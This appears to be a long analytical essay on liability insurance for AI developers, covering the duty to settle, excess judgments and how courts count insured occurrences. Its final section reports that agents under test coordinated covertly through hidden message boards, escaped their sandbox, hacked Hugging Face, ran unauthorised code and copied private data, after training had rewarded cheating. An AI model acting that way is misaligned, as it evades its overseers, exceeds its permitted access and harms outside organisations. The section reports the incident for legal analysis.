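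State Farm therefore owed about $10.2 million in all, about 200 times the $50,000 it could have settled for. Under the 1984 deal, roughly $9 million of that would go to Slusher and Ospital's estate, more than two decades after the crash.

An insurer that refused the $100 million offer in the AI example seems unlikely to face a similar multiple, which would be $8.1 billion, or nine times the $900 million excess. The U.S. Supreme Court tied its suggestion of a one-to-one ratio to the Campbells' already substantial compensation, and $900 million is far larger. Punitive damages also require much worse conduct than a careless refusal. The same limit on ratios is a serious obstacle to Weil's near-miss awards of 200 times the actual loss.

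### What the rule leaves out

The duty to settle applies only to claims that the policy covers, so an insurer with a valid AI exclusion can refuse every settlement offer without risk. But the California Supreme Court held in *Comunale* that an insurer that wrongly denies cover does so at its own risk, even if it had some grounds for the denial.

Silent cover exposes insurers to this danger. Suppose a small AI company has a $10 million general liability policy that doesn't mention AI. Its insurer decides that the policy doesn't cover attacks by AI agents and refuses the victim's reasonable offer to settle for $10 million. The victim then wins $200 million. In California, the insurer could owe all $200 million if a court later finds that the policy did cover the claim. That gives insurers another reason to write AI exclusions, which remove the cover and the uncertainty about it.

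Another gap arises when the policyholder controls its own defence, as large companies often prefer. *Stowers* rested on the insurer's exclusive control, which an insurer that only reimburses the developer afterwards lacks. But many of these policies pay for a settlement only if the insurer agreed to it beforehand. An insurer that withholds consent can gamble on a trial just as it could if it ran the defence, and section 24 of the Restatement applies the duty to it. Some states' courts may not go that far.

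If the developer's insurer is its own captive, the duty adds very little, because the developer would be suing a company it owns.

Some policies have a consent-to-settle clause, which prevents the insurer from settling unless the policyholder agrees. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, an informal research memo, suggests that developers may use these clauses to fight early AI cases for longer, because they worry about their reputation and setting a precedent. If the developer rejects a settlement offer, the insurer can hardly be at fault for refusing it.

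Insurers often pair a clause requiring the policyholder's consent to settle with a "hammer clause". In its strictest form, the hammer clause limits what the insurer owes to the amount it could have settled for. If a developer rejects a $40 million settlement that its insurer wanted to accept, and then loses $1 billion at trial, the insurer pays $40 million instead of its full $100 million limit. The developer owes the other $960 million. Milder versions split the cost above the rejected settlement between the insurer and the developer.

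Defence costs also affect whether the insurer settles. Under many policies, the insurer pays them on top of the limit. If the defence in the $100 million example costs $30 million, an insurer with no duty to settle would expect to spend $90 million by going to trial, nearly as much as the offer. If defence costs instead come out of the limit, only $70 million is left to compensate the victim and protect the policyholder. The insurer's expected cost of trial falls to $72 million, which makes trial more attractive.

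According to the memo, the duty to settle discourages a long defence, which uses up the limit and raises the risk that the insurer will refuse a reasonable offer. Victims should still make their offers early. Once the insurer has spent $30 million on lawyers, a $100 million offer exceeds what is left of the limit, and refusing it may no longer breach the duty.

Punitive damages against the policyholder are another gap, at least in California. The leading case is the California Supreme Court's *PPG Industries, Inc. v. Transamerica Ins. Co.* (1999). Solaglas had installed a truck's windshield with silicone, although the manufacturer's manual required urethane. In a 1982 collision the windshield popped out, and the driver went through the opening and became quadriplegic. Transamerica, which had insured Solaglas for $1.5 million, refused an offer to settle within that limit. A jury then awarded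 the driver $5.1 million in compensation and $1 million in punitive damages.

Transamerica paid its $1.5 million plus interest and costs, and the insurer covering the next layer paid the remaining $3.6 million of compensation. PPG, which had taken over Solaglas's liabilities, had to pay the $1 million punitive award. It sued Transamerica for the money, arguing that a settlement would have prevented the award.

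The court rejected this by four votes to three. The majority accepted that Miller would have won no punitive damages if Transamerica had settled, but held that a wrongdoer may not pass its punishment on to its insurer and, through higher premiums, to the public. Justice Mosk, dissenting, argued that an insurer that breaches its duty is paying for its own wrong, so making it pay these damages does not insure the policyholder's misconduct.

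The majority's rule keeps the punishment on the developer, but it also brings back the conflict that the duty was meant to solve. Suppose $900 million of the possible $1 billion judgment is punitive. The insurer can then lose only the $100 million of compensation, so trial costs it an expected $60 million, and it again has a financial reason to refuse the $100 million offer. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) recommends expanding punitive damages to deal with catastrophic, uninsurable risks, which would make this problem worse. A court could still impose separate punitive damages on the insurer for its own malicious or fraudulent conduct, as in the Utah case, but refusing an offer because trial has a lower expected cost may not qualify.

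If the insurer of a lower layer wrongly refuses to settle, the insurer above it often pays first, as Solaglas's second insurer did. In most states, the higher insurer can then sue the lower one in the policyholder's place. A developer's insurers might therefore sue each other over the duty to settle without changing what the victim receives.

### Outside the United States

The duty to pay an excess judgment is largely an American rule. Canadian courts recognise a similar duty but have applied it much less often. In England, an insurer that runs a policyholder's defence must consider the policyholder's interests in good faith, but no comparable line of cases makes it pay above the limit for refusing a settlement offer. English courts mainly discourage bad refusals by ordering a defendant that should have settled to pay extra interest and legal costs. Continental Europe does not appear to have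 a well-established equivalent either.

Italy's new right of direct action lets victims sue a developer's liability insurer without getting an assignment. It probably doesn't raise the amount they can recover, because a direct claim is normally limited to what the insurer agreed to pay under the policy.

A foreign victim of an American developer might still benefit from the American rule. The claim for the excess belongs to the developer and arises from its insurance policy, so the law that governs the policy matters more than where the victim lives. A hospital in Milan that took over a Californian developer's claim could in principle rely on *Comunale*, unless the policy specified another law or required arbitration abroad.

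## Does the excess-judgment rule still work in a catastrophe?

The excess-judgment rule would probably have little effect after an AI catastrophe with thousands of victims, because no single victim could offer a settlement that ends the developer's liability. It could matter more if one or two claimants suffered most of the loss, but then it can force an insurer to pay a large settlement for a developer that had little left to protect.

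Applying the rule to such a case is analysis, not settled law. Weil has written a paper on insurance for judgment-proof AI companies, *Overcoming Judgment-Proofness*, which Trout listed as forthcoming in December 2025. No published version seems to be available.

### Thousands of victims and one policy limit

Suppose a small AI developer has $200 million in assets and a liability policy with a $100 million limit. Its model helps cause a disaster that injures 10,000 people. Each has a claim worth $3 million, so the total is $30 billion.

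In Texas, an insurer's duty to settle normally begins with an offer from the victim. Butler's *Does a Liability Insurer Have a Duty to Initiate Settlement Negotiations* quotes the state Supreme Court's reason, given in *Garcia* (1994), that a victim who makes a reasonable offer early forces the insurer to accept it or risk being unable to accept it later.

That reasoning works when one victim can settle the whole case, but in the AI example each victim can release only their own claim. If the insurer pays 33 people in full, it has spent nearly all of its limit. The developer still owes $29.9 billion to the other 9,967 and is bankrupt whether or not the insurer settles.

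The Texas Supreme Court faced a small version of this problem in *Texas Farmers Insurance Co. v. Soriano* (1994). Richard Soriano had $20,000 of cover when he caused a crash that killed his passenger Adolfo Lopez and a member of the Medina family. The insurer offered the Medinas the full $20,000, which they refused. It then settled the Lopez claim for $5,000 and offered the Medinas the remaining $15,000. They demanded $20,000, won about $172,000 at trial, and took over Soriano's claim against the insurer.

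The court ruled for the insurer, holding that an insurer may make a reasonable settlement with one victim even if this leaves less money, or none, for the others. By analogy, the AI insurer could settle with the first 33 victims who made reasonable offers and owe the rest nothing.

It would also have a strong reason to do so quickly. Standard general liability policies end the insurer's duty to defend once it has used up the limit on settlements or judgments. If defending each lawsuit cost $50,000, defending all 10,000 would cost $500 million, five times the policy limit. An insurer that spent its limit in the first month could leave the developer to face thousands of lawsuits without a lawyer. (Many specialist policies avoid this by counting defence costs toward the limit.)

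Florida's courts have been less willing to let insurers pay whoever comes first. In *Farinas v. Florida Farm Bureau* (2003), an insurer had spent its whole limit on a few of the claims from a crash with many victims. An appeal court held that the insurer had to investigate all the claims, try to settle as many as possible, and keep the remaining excess judgments as small as it reasonably could, and that a jury should decide whether it had done so. After an AI disaster, a jury could therefore second-guess an insurer's choice of which 33 people out of 10,000 to pay.

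A 2023 Florida law protects insurers when competing claims from one occurrence may exceed the policy limit. An insurer owes nothing above the limit for failing to pay particular claimants if it takes one of two steps within 90 days of learning about the claims. It can file an interpleader, a lawsuit that brings all the claimants before a court to divide the money, or, if the claimants agree, it can make the whole limit available through binding arbitration.

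A claimant who goes through the arbitration must release the developer. The statute requires no such release after an interpleader, so the developer could still owe $29.9 billion. The insurer must continue to defend the developer.

Section 26 of the Restatement is broadly similar but has no deadline like Florida's 90 days. It requires the insurer to make a good-faith effort to settle the claims in a way that minimises the policyholder's overall exposure. The insurer can meet this duty by paying its limit into court and naming all known claimants, as long as it keeps defending the policyholder.

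The victims' lawyers could try to make a joint offer, but a lawyer who negotiates a group settlement needs each client's informed consent. A class action can bind people who never hired a lawyer, but members of a class seeking money can usually opt out. After a biological attack, some victims might not be ill yet. An insurer could still negotiate a deal that takes effect only if, say, 95% of victims accept, but the developer would still face claims from the other 5%. On a $30 billion loss, that is $1.5 billion, more than seven times the developer's assets.

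The rule is easier to apply when the loss is concentrated. If an AI agent wrecked equipment belonging to one electricity company, for example, that company could offer to release its entire claim for the policy limit, and the insurer would decide whether to settle as it would in an ordinary case.

### When the developer has little left to protect

The usual argument for the duty to settle is that an insurer that rejects a settlement offer risks its policyholder's money. Sykes (1993) points out in *Judicial Limitations on the Discretion of Liability Insurers to Settle or Litigate* that a judgment-proof policyholder has little money to lose. The excess-judgment rule then makes the insurer liable for losses that neither it nor the policyholder would otherwise have paid.

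In this example, the same developer, with $200 million of assets and a $100 million policy limit, faces only one claimant, who offers to settle for $100 million. At trial there is a 20% chance of a $1 billion judgment and an 80% chance that the developer owes nothing. The example ignores legal costs.

| | Expected result of a trial, with no duty to settle | Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer pays | $20 million | $100 million |
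| Developer pays | $40 million | $0 |
| Victim receives | $60 million | $100 million |

Together, the insurer and developer expect to lose $60 million at trial, so a $100 million settlement would make them $40 million worse off. If they had discussed such a case before signing the policy, they would probably have agreed to go to trial. But once the offer arrives, the developer wants the insurer to accept it because the insurer pays.

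The excess-judgment rule requires the insurer to act as if its policy had no limit. The expected judgment is $200 million, twice the offer, so the insurer has to settle. The victim gains $40 million and the developer saves $40 million. The insurer covers both by paying an extra $80 million.

Let *A* be the developer's assets, and let *p*, *L*, *J* and *S* again stand for the chance of losing, the policy limit, the judgment and the settlement offer. If the judgment exceeds the limit and the developer's assets combined, the insurer and developer together gain from settling only when *S* is less than *p* × (*L* + *A*), but the rule requires settlement whenever *S* is less than *p* × *J*. With an offer of $100 million, they would want to settle only if the chance of losing were above 33%, while the rule would require the insurer to settle if it were above 10%.

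This gap grows with the size of the disaster. If the possible judgment is $30 billion, the rule requires the insurer to pay its whole limit to anyone with more than about a 0.3% chance of winning. The 33% threshold does not change, because the developer still has only $200 million.

### Who gains and who pays

The insurer recovers the cost of forced settlements through premiums. If the claim in the table has a 1% chance of arising each year, the rule raises the insurer's expected annual cost from $200,000 to $1 million. The developer then pays roughly $800,000 more in premium to avoid an expected uninsured loss of $400,000. It might be willing to pay somewhat more than $400,000 for the certainty, but Sykes notes that a policyholder with few assets would not pay much extra to protect them.

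The same figures can support the rule, because the expected judgment was $200 million and, without the rule, the victim would get only $60 million from a trial. Making the insurer pay $100 million moves the developer's insurance costs closer to the harm it may cause. If premiums track risk, a dangerous developer pays more. Sykes leaves the victim out of his comparison because he asks what the insurer and policyholder would want from their contract. That is a reasonable way to interpret a private contract, but a legislature that makes insurance compulsory presumably does so for the victims' sake.

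Sykes recognises that society's interests can differ from those of the insurer and the insured, and he worries that the rule could harm victims in another way. In his model, a judgment-proof company responds to the rule by buying a lower limit, because victims then ask for less and the insurer has to settle. The company protects its own assets with less insurance, and more of the harm falls on other people. A mandate with a fixed minimum limit would mostly remove this worry, because the developer couldn't reduce its cover below that minimum.

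But a mandate would also have to stop insurers from buying out the developer's right to sue over a refusal to settle. In the example, the insurer could pay the developer $50 million to give up that right. The insurer would then expect to spend $70 million in total instead of $100 million, and the developer would come out $10 million ahead after its expected loss at trial. The victim's expected recovery would fall back to $60 million. Sykes thinks courts might refuse to enforce such a deal, and a statute could expressly make it unenforceable.

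There is also weak evidence about what policyholders want. Large companies can negotiate their insurance, yet Sykes knew of no evidence that they regularly asked for a clause limiting the insurer's right to refuse settlements, though they had obtained consent-to-settle clauses. Logue (1994), in *Solving the Judgment-Proof Problem*, answers that they may see no need to ask for a limit the courts already impose. Reinsurers do bargain for contract terms, which often require an insurer to notify them of threatening claims and consult them about the defence.

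Logue would still limit the duty mainly to ordinary consumers, such as car owners, who don't understand what they are giving up. This argument offers OpenAI little protection, because it can hire its own insurance lawyers. The argument applies somewhat better to a small business that buys a standard policy and uses an AI agent to answer customers.

The economist Michael Meurer, whose work Sykes discusses, showed that an insurer's limited stake can help a policyholder by making the insurer bargain harder. In one of Sykes's examples, an uninsured defendant would settle for $30,000, while an insurer controlling the case would pay at most $27,500. The duty to settle removes this advantage. Meurer still thought the duty was good for society, partly because it avoids wasteful trials and encourages companies to take proper care.

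### Does an insolvent developer suffer any damage?

An insurer might argue that its refusal did no harm beyond the developer's $200 million, because owing $900 million instead of $200 million makes no difference to a company that loses everything either way. Michigan's Supreme Court accepted this kind of argument in *Frankenmuth v. Keeley* (1990), limiting the policyholder's damages to the assets she had or could reasonably expect to acquire soon.

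Logue supports this limit. If the insurer in the example refuses the offer and loses at trial, it pays its $100 million policy limit plus the developer's $200 million, so the expected cost of refusing is 20% of $300 million, or $60 million. The insurer therefore goes to trial, as the two contracting parties would have wanted. If the claim succeeds, the victim can collect $300 million but not $1 billion.

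Most courts have rejected the Michigan limit and do not consider what the policyholder owns. One reason to agree is that the limit gives insurers more freedom to gamble when their policyholders are poor. An insurer would risk little money by mistreating someone like Rosina Crisci, who was left destitute by a $91,000 excess judgment. A judgment can also remain enforceable against someone for years and damage their credit, even if they have nothing to pay with today.

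This argument is less persuasive for a company. A bankrupt developer can close, having lost no more than it owned, and its shareholders do not normally owe its debts. An extra $700 million of debt mostly harms its other creditors, who must share the remaining assets with the victim.

The Michigan approach would be hard to apply to AI companies. Sykes objects that insurers would have to investigate and value everything a policyholder owns, and that policyholders would have a reason to lie. If a start-up's main asset is a model that has just caused a disaster, the model's value on the day of the settlement offer could be very different from its value after the trial. The court would have to decide which value the insurer should have used.

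*The Value of a Statistical Judgment*, by Ezra Friedman of Northwestern University (not the Friedman who proposed that AI companies share liability), offers another possible limit. It would cap the insurer's extra liability at an amount based on what the policyholder would pay to avoid the risk of a large excess judgment. If a developer would pay $2.5 million to remove a 1% chance of such a judgment, the cap might be $250 million. This avoids treating a company with $200 million as if it feared losing $30 billion, but a court would have to estimate how much the developer would have paid, and the developer would have an incentive to exaggerate.

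### What changes when several insurers share the risk

Insurers call a stack of layered policies a tower. Suppose the developer's first insurer covers losses up to $100 million, the second covers the next $400 million, and the third covers the next $500 million. The claimant again offers to settle for $100 million and has a 20% chance of winning $1 billion.

The first insurer's expected loss at trial is still $20 million, but the second insurer expects to lose $80 million and the third $100 million. Together they expect to lose $200 million, so as a group they should accept the offer. Sykes's objection no longer applies because the insurers can pay a $1 billion judgment. If the first insurer refuses the offer and loses at trial, the two above it can pay their shares and then sue it to recover the money (subrogation).

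Larger offers are harder to accept because they need money from several insurers. If the claimant wants $1 billion to settle a $30 billion claim, all three insurers have to pay their full limits, and any one of them can block the deal. In Texas, a higher insurer's duty usually does not begin until the insurer below has offered its limit, so the third insurer can wait while the first two argue, even if the claimant has set a deadline.

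Sykes's problem also returns when a possible judgment exceeds the top of the insurance tower. If there is a 20% chance of a $30 billion judgment, the insurers and the developer together have an expected loss of only $240 million. The rule is based on the full expected judgment of $6 billion, so it requires them to pay $1 billion to settle.

### Who would pay a $29 billion excess?

If the third insurer alone blocked that settlement, it might owe the $29 billion above the tower. Its reinsurers wouldn't necessarily share that loss, because reinsurance normally follows the terms of the original policy, including its limit. An insurer that wants reinsurance for excess judgments has to buy it specifically.

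Two common clauses provide this help. A clause for losses in excess of policy limits covers the part of a judgment that an insurer owes because it failed to settle. A clause for extra-contractual obligations covers other liability for mishandling a claim, which may include punitive damages where the law allows it. Both often leave the insurer with a share of the loss, and the reinsurance contract has its own limit. If that limit were $500 million, the insurer would still have to pay $28.5 billion.

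An insurer that can't pay an excess judgment is judgment-proof, just like the developer, so it has less reason to settle. Suppose a claimant with a 1% chance of winning $30 billion offers to settle for $100 million, and a single insurer with $5 billion of capital covers the claim. The rule is meant to make the insurer settle by exposing it to an expected loss of $300 million at trial. But the insurer can lose only its $5 billion, so its expected loss is $50 million and it has a reason to go to trial.

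The insurer's failure would then hurt people who had nothing to do with AI. A hospital or homeowner insured by the same company might have to rely on a state guaranty fund, which pays some of a failed insurer's unpaid claims. These funds often pay no more than a few hundred thousand dollars per claim and generally exclude damages for bad faith. Most also exclude surplus lines insurers, the lightly regulated companies that cover unusual risks and are likely to sell many AI policies.

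Trout favours a mandate that leads AI developers to form a mutual insurer, which would spread the excess differently. If the mutual refused a reasonable offer to settle a claim against one member and then lost the case, the other members would bear the cost as its owners. Google, for example, could end up paying because the mutual misjudged a lawsuit against a rival. That risk might make members watch the mutual's claims department closely, but it could also discourage developers from joining.

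### Would uncapped exposure drive insurers away?

An insurer can avoid an excess judgment by accepting every reasonable offer within the limit. In principle, a $100 million policy exposes it to a $30 billion loss only if it makes a serious mistake. American insurers have been subject to this duty to settle for decades and still sell liability policies.

Insurers may be more afraid with AI claims that a jury will wrongly find their refusal to settle unreasonable. The jury judges the refusal after learning that the victim won. Sykes notes that nobody brings one of these cases unless the judgment exceeded the policy limit, so jurors see only the refusals that turned out badly. He suspects that this pushes the negligence standard toward strict liability. With little experience of AI lawsuits, an insurer would struggle to show that it was right to give a claim only a 0.2% chance of winning.

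In *Recent Developments in Third-Party Bad Faith*, Baker urged insurers to prepare to argue against the American Law Institute's draft rules, which he thought could significantly expand their liability. The insurers' opposition shows that they care about excess judgments, but not that they would leave the market over them. The AI exclusions that CSIS counted don't show this either, because an exclusion removes both ordinary claims and excess judgments, so we can't tell which the insurer feared.

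*Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) cites cyber insurance as the precedent for AI cover. Cyber insurance is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States, where the duty to settle applies. But much of it pays for the policyholder's own losses, for which no third party can make a settlement offer. It also doesn't test how insurers would react to possible judgments of tens of billions of dollars.

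Some insurers seem likely to withdraw if a mandate requires coverage of catastrophic risks without a dependable cap on what insurers could owe. An insurer with $5 billion of capital might accept a 1% chance of losing $100 million, but not a small and unknowable chance of losing the whole company. A government can require developers to buy insurance more easily than it can require insurers to sell it. If insurers refuse, the mandate stops developers from operating unless the law provides another way to comply.

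### Which rule should a mandate use?

A legislature could keep the ordinary duty to settle, make insurers strictly liable for refusing settlement offers within the policy limit, or guarantee that insurers who promptly pay the limit into court will owe nothing beyond it.

| Rule | One claimant with a 20% chance of winning $1 billion | 10,000 claimants with $3 million each | Most the insurer could owe |
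|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary duty | Insurer settles for $100 million | Insurer must use its $100 million reasonably | Entire judgment, after an unreasonable refusal |
| Strict liability | Insurer settles for $100 million | Unworkable without an exception | Entire judgment, after any refusal |
| Firm cap | Insurer settles or pays $100 million into court | Insurer pays $100 million into court | $100 million plus defence costs |

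Logue describes a version of strict liability that limits damages to the policyholder's assets. Strict liability is simple to apply when there is one claimant, but in a catastrophe 10,000 victims could each offer on the same day to settle for $3 million. Every offer would be within the policy limit, but the insurer could accept only 33. Applied literally, the rule would make it liable for refusing the other 9,967. Any strict-liability statute would therefore need an exception for competing claims, which insurers and victims would then fight over.

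Strict liability for insurers would also come close to making the insurance unlimited. Logue asked, as a deliberate provocation, whether universal and unlimited compulsory insurance would make the judgment-proof problem disappear. Sykes was sceptical. A promise of unlimited cover is worth no more than the capital of the insurer that makes it, which is an obvious problem for a $30 billion AI loss. The ALI Adviser's *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* raises a related concern that strict liability for AI companies would substantially increase the cost of compensating injuries through insurance.

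The firm cap gives the insurer a predictable maximum loss and also helps victims. If the insurer pays the single claimant $100 million without obtaining a release, the claimant can still pursue the developer's $200 million. A 20% chance of winning that is worth another $40 million, so the claimant expects $140 million instead of the $100 million from a settlement. The developer still has its own money at stake, so it would prefer the insurer to obtain a release.

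The legislature would have to decide who keeps the money if the developer then wins in court. If the insurer gets it back, paying into court costs little more than going to trial, but victims may wait years for the money. If victims keep it, they receive help quickly, even from a developer that wasn't liable. That would turn the first $100 million into something close to no-fault compensation, and premiums would have to reflect it. Florida's statute does not directly settle this for an AI mandate, because legislators wrote it for ordinary liability claims.

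For catastrophic losses, the firm cap looks like the best of the three, provided that insurers lose its protection if they wrongly deny cover or miss the deadline. The ordinary duty makes more sense for claims that one settlement can end. Under the cap, victims would give up the chance of a huge excess award, but that chance depends on an insurer making a bad decision and having enough money to pay the award. A higher compulsory limit would help them more reliably. Raising it from $100 million to $500 million would make another $400 million available without anyone having to prove that an insurer behaved unreasonably.

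## Is an AI catastrophe one insured event, many, or none?

An AI catastrophe could count as one insured event, thousands, or none, and no court seems to have decided which. The count can change what an insurer owes by hundreds of millions of dollars, because most liability policies apply both the retention and the main limit to each "occurrence".

### Why the count matters

Suppose a developer's policy has a $10 million retention per occurrence, a $100 million limit per occurrence above that, and a $500 million total limit for the year. A flaw in its medical model injures 1,000 patients, 50 at each of 20 hospital companies. A court might count one occurrence for the flaw, 20 for the sales to the hospital companies, or 1,000 for the injuries.

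| What the court counts | Occurrences | Insurer pays if each patient loses $5 million | Insurer pays if each patient loses $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flaw | 1 | $100 million | $100 million |
| Each sale | 20 | $500 million | $500 million |
| Each injury | 1,000 | $0 | $500 million |

A thousand losses of $5 million each total $5 billion. If they count as one occurrence, the developer pays the first $10 million, the insurer pays the next $100 million, and the developer owes the rest. If each loss is a separate occurrence, the insurer pays nothing because every loss is smaller than the $10 million retention. If each sale is an occurrence, there are 20 losses of $250 million. The insurer would owe $100 million on each, but its total limit caps the payout at $500 million.

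Whether the developer and the insurer prefer one occurrence or many depends on the size of each victim's loss. Let *R* be the retention, *L* the limit per occurrence and *n* the number of victims, each with the same loss. The developer is better off with one occurrence than with *n* when each loss is below *R* + *L*/*n*, which is $10.1 million in this example. Above that figure, the developer would prefer 1,000 occurrences and the insurer would prefer one.

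At today's policy limits, the number of insured events makes little difference to the victims of a very large catastrophe. If the patients lose $50 million each, their losses total $50 billion, and even the most favorable count gets them only 1% of that from the insurer. The count would matter more under a mandate with much higher limits.

Uncertainty about the number of occurrences also makes the duty to settle harder to apply. A joint offer from the patients to settle for $400 million would be within the limit if there were 20 occurrences but far above it if there was one. The insurer would have to respond before a court had decided the number. If it wrongly insisted on a single occurrence, a court might treat it like the insurer in *Comunale*, which wrongly denied cover.

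### How courts count

The standard American general liability policy defines an occurrence as an accident, including "continuous or repeated exposure to substantially the same general harmful conditions". This wording leaves a lot of room for argument, and the states have developed different tests.

Most American courts count occurrences by the cause of the harm. If one cause produced all the injuries without interruption, there was one occurrence, however many people were hurt. Choosing the cause can be difficult. In *Maurice Pincoffs Co. v. St. Paul Fire & Marine* (1971), an importer had sold contaminated bird seed to eight dealers, and birds died. A federal appeals court held that the sales, not the contamination, made the importer liable, so there were eight occurrences. A developer that sells a flawed model to 20 hospital companies resembles the importer, except that it also made the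 product, so a court could reasonably treat the flaw as the cause and find one occurrence.

A few courts have counted occurrences by their effects. In *Lombard v. Sewerage & Water Board of New Orleans* (1973), building a drainage canal damaged many properties, and Louisiana's Supreme Court treated the damage to each owner as a separate occurrence. On that approach, the harm to the 1,000 patients counts as 1,000 occurrences.

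New York courts ask whether an ordinary person would see one unfortunate event or several. They look at how close together the incidents were in time and space, and whether they belong to one unbroken chain of causes. In a 1959 case, the state's highest court found two accidents when two walls on a construction site gave way nearly an hour apart in the same rainstorm. In 1973 it found only one when a car hit an oncoming vehicle and then, almost at once, another.

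The same court applied this test to asbestos in *Appalachian Insurance Co. v. General Electric* (2007). Roughly 400,000 people had brought claims over asbestos insulation on General Electric's turbines. The company argued that its failure to warn was a single occurrence, so that the combined claims would reach its higher layers of insurance. The court held that each person's exposure was a separate occurrence, because the claimants had worked at different sites in different years.

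The injured patients look much like the turbine workers, because the model harmed them in different hospitals on different days. A New York court would probably find 1,000 occurrences, and with losses of $5 million each, the insurer would pay nothing. The result might differ if the flawed model caused one blackout that hurt 1,000 people in the same hour.

### The World Trade Center

Probably the best-known dispute over how to count insured events began after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Silverstein Properties had just taken a 99-year lease on the World Trade Center and insured it for about $3.5 billion per occurrence. The loss was far greater. The appeal court explained in *World Trade Center Properties v. Hartford Fire Insurance Company* (2003) that Silverstein could recover up to $3.5 billion if the two planes were one occurrence and up to $7 billion if they were two. The policy covered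 Silverstein's own property, so the case is only an analogy for liability cover.

About two dozen insurers had agreed to provide the cover, but only one had issued a final policy when the planes hit. The court had to work out which draft wording bound each insurer. The broker's draft treated all losses as one occurrence if they were "attributable directly or indirectly to one cause or to one series of similar causes". The court held that the attacks were plainly one occurrence under this definition. Travelers had used its own form, which didn't define "occurrence", and the court refused to rule that the attacks were necessarily two occurrences under that form.

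Juries decided the question for most of the remaining insurers. After a ten-week trial and more than two weeks of deliberation, the first jury found in May 2004 for the reinsurer Swiss Re, which meant the attacks were one event, according to its lawyers' account in Simpson Thacher's *Second Circuit Affirms Trial Court in World Trade Center Suit* (2006). A separate jury found that the same attacks were two events for nine other insurers, and an appeal court let both results stand, Claims Journal (2006) reports.

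Insurers with $2.41 billion of the programme's $3.55 billion limit had to pay only once, according to figures in Business Insurance (2007). The others covered the remaining $1.14 billion and could owe it twice. The most that all the insurers could owe was therefore about $4.7 billion, in line with the maximum of $4.68 billion given by Claims Journal (2007). They had paid about half of that by the time seven of them settled the rest of the dispute for $2 billion, more than five years after the attacks.

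According to a Mondaq article on the case, the broker's definition grouped related losses to benefit the policyholder. The reason was presumably that a policyholder with many small losses would then pay only one deductible. But Silverstein had two enormous losses, and the grouping cost him dearly. An AI developer choosing its wording today faces the same risk, because it can't know whether it will have many small losses or a few enormous ones.

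### Harm that builds up over years

Some AI harms have no obvious date. A model that hospitals use to set drug doses might overdose patients slightly for years before anyone notices. Most general liability policies cover injury that happens during the policy year, even if the victim sues much later, so a court has to decide which years' policies apply.

Asbestos raised this problem because the disease develops over decades. Some courts assigned the injury to the years the victim breathed the fibres, some to the year the disease appeared, and others to every year in between. In *Keene Corp. v. Insurance Company of North America* (1981), a federal appeals court held that every policy in force from the first exposure until the disease appeared covered the injury, and that Keene could choose one of them to pay its whole liability, up to that policy's limit. Many courts have treated pollution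 seeping through soil similarly.

They still disagree about how to divide the cost. Suppose the dosing model causes $120 million of injuries, spread evenly over four years, and a court counts them as one occurrence. The developer had the policy from the earlier example only in the first year, because its insurer then added an AI exclusion.

- If the court divides the loss by year, as New York's highest court did for pollution in *Consolidated Edison v. Allstate* (2002), the first year's share is $30 million. The developer pays its $10 million retention and the insurer pays $20 million.
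- If the court lets the developer collect the whole loss from one year's policy, as in *Keene*, the insurer pays its full $100 million.

The new AI exclusions make this difference more important because they leave some years without cover. Under a 2018 New York decision, a company bears the share of the loss assigned to any year in which it had no insurance, even if nobody was selling it. New Jersey is more generous when cover was unavailable. A developer that tried and failed to buy AI insurance in 2028 could be much worse off in New York.

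Claims-made policies avoid most of this by covering claims that victims first make during the policy year. Cyber and errors and omissions insurance usually works this way. If the dosing model's victims all sue in the fourth year, the fourth year's policy applies, provided it doesn't exclude AI or acts before a certain date. This is more predictable for an insurer, which can stop renewing as soon as a danger becomes known. For victims it can be worse, because the developer may have had cover when the model hurt them and none when they sued. Many of these policies let a developer report a problem early so that the current year's policy applies to later claims, but the developer has to know about the problem.

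A change in the law can also produce claims about old conduct. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* gives the example of privacy or copyright rulings that make past training grounds for new lawsuits. Such lawsuits can trigger policies from earlier years, whose insurers never considered the risk.

### How many events was the Hugging Face breach?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an online library of models and datasets. No damage has been reported, so there may never be a large claim. But the published investigations describe the breach in enough detail to show how the tests for counting insured events would apply.

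According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that should have worked alone found ways during training in May and June to leave each other messages and reach the internet. One OpenAI team saw some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July didn't grasp its significance. OpenAI rebuilt the affected system, which wiped the messages, and restarted its cybersecurity tests. By 8 July the agents had set up a new message board, and over the following days they broke into Hugging Face.

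*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from the AI evaluation group METR, describes a coordinated hack that lasted several days. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that about 1,200 agents sent 70,000 messages and 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI did not learn that its agents were responsible until about a week later.

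A lawyer could find the "occurrence" in at least four places. The policy in the first table shows what would be at stake if a similar breach did serious damage. Suppose the breach costs five companies $140 million each, $700 million in total, and 700 agents contribute equally.

| Possible occurrence | Number | Insurer pays | Developer owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision to train the model in that way | 1 | $100 million | $600 million |
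| The set-up of the test | 1 | $100 million | $600 million |
| Each agent's part in the attack | 700 | $0 | $700 million |
| Each company's loss | 5 | $500 million | $200 million |

OpenAI's own findings give some support to counting the training decision as the occurrence. The company found that training had rewarded increasingly complex forms of cheating, which may have made the model more inclined to cheat in the tests. But that approach could group far too much together, since anything the same model did later, to anyone, might belong to the same occurrence. It also fits the facts imperfectly, because agents running a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, separately copied some of Hugging Face's private data into a public dataset.

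Under the cause test, the way OpenAI set up the tests is a more natural choice of cause. OpenAI ran them with reduced safeguards, and 198 of the 898 tasks were ones that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board. If agents had also harmed outsiders in June, the rebuilding of the system in July might split the events into two occurrences, because OpenAI had intervened and then chosen to start again.

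Counting each agent's actions as a separate event seems artificial, because nobody could sensibly divide the damage among them. One agent shared login details it had found, another used them to get further in, and hundreds then joined. But under New York's test, the count depends on whether anything intervened between cause and harm, and a separate agent's decision might qualify. OpenAI describes an agent that paused before running unauthorised code until another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. An insurer could call that a fresh decision, while a developer could argue that both agents were part of a single system.

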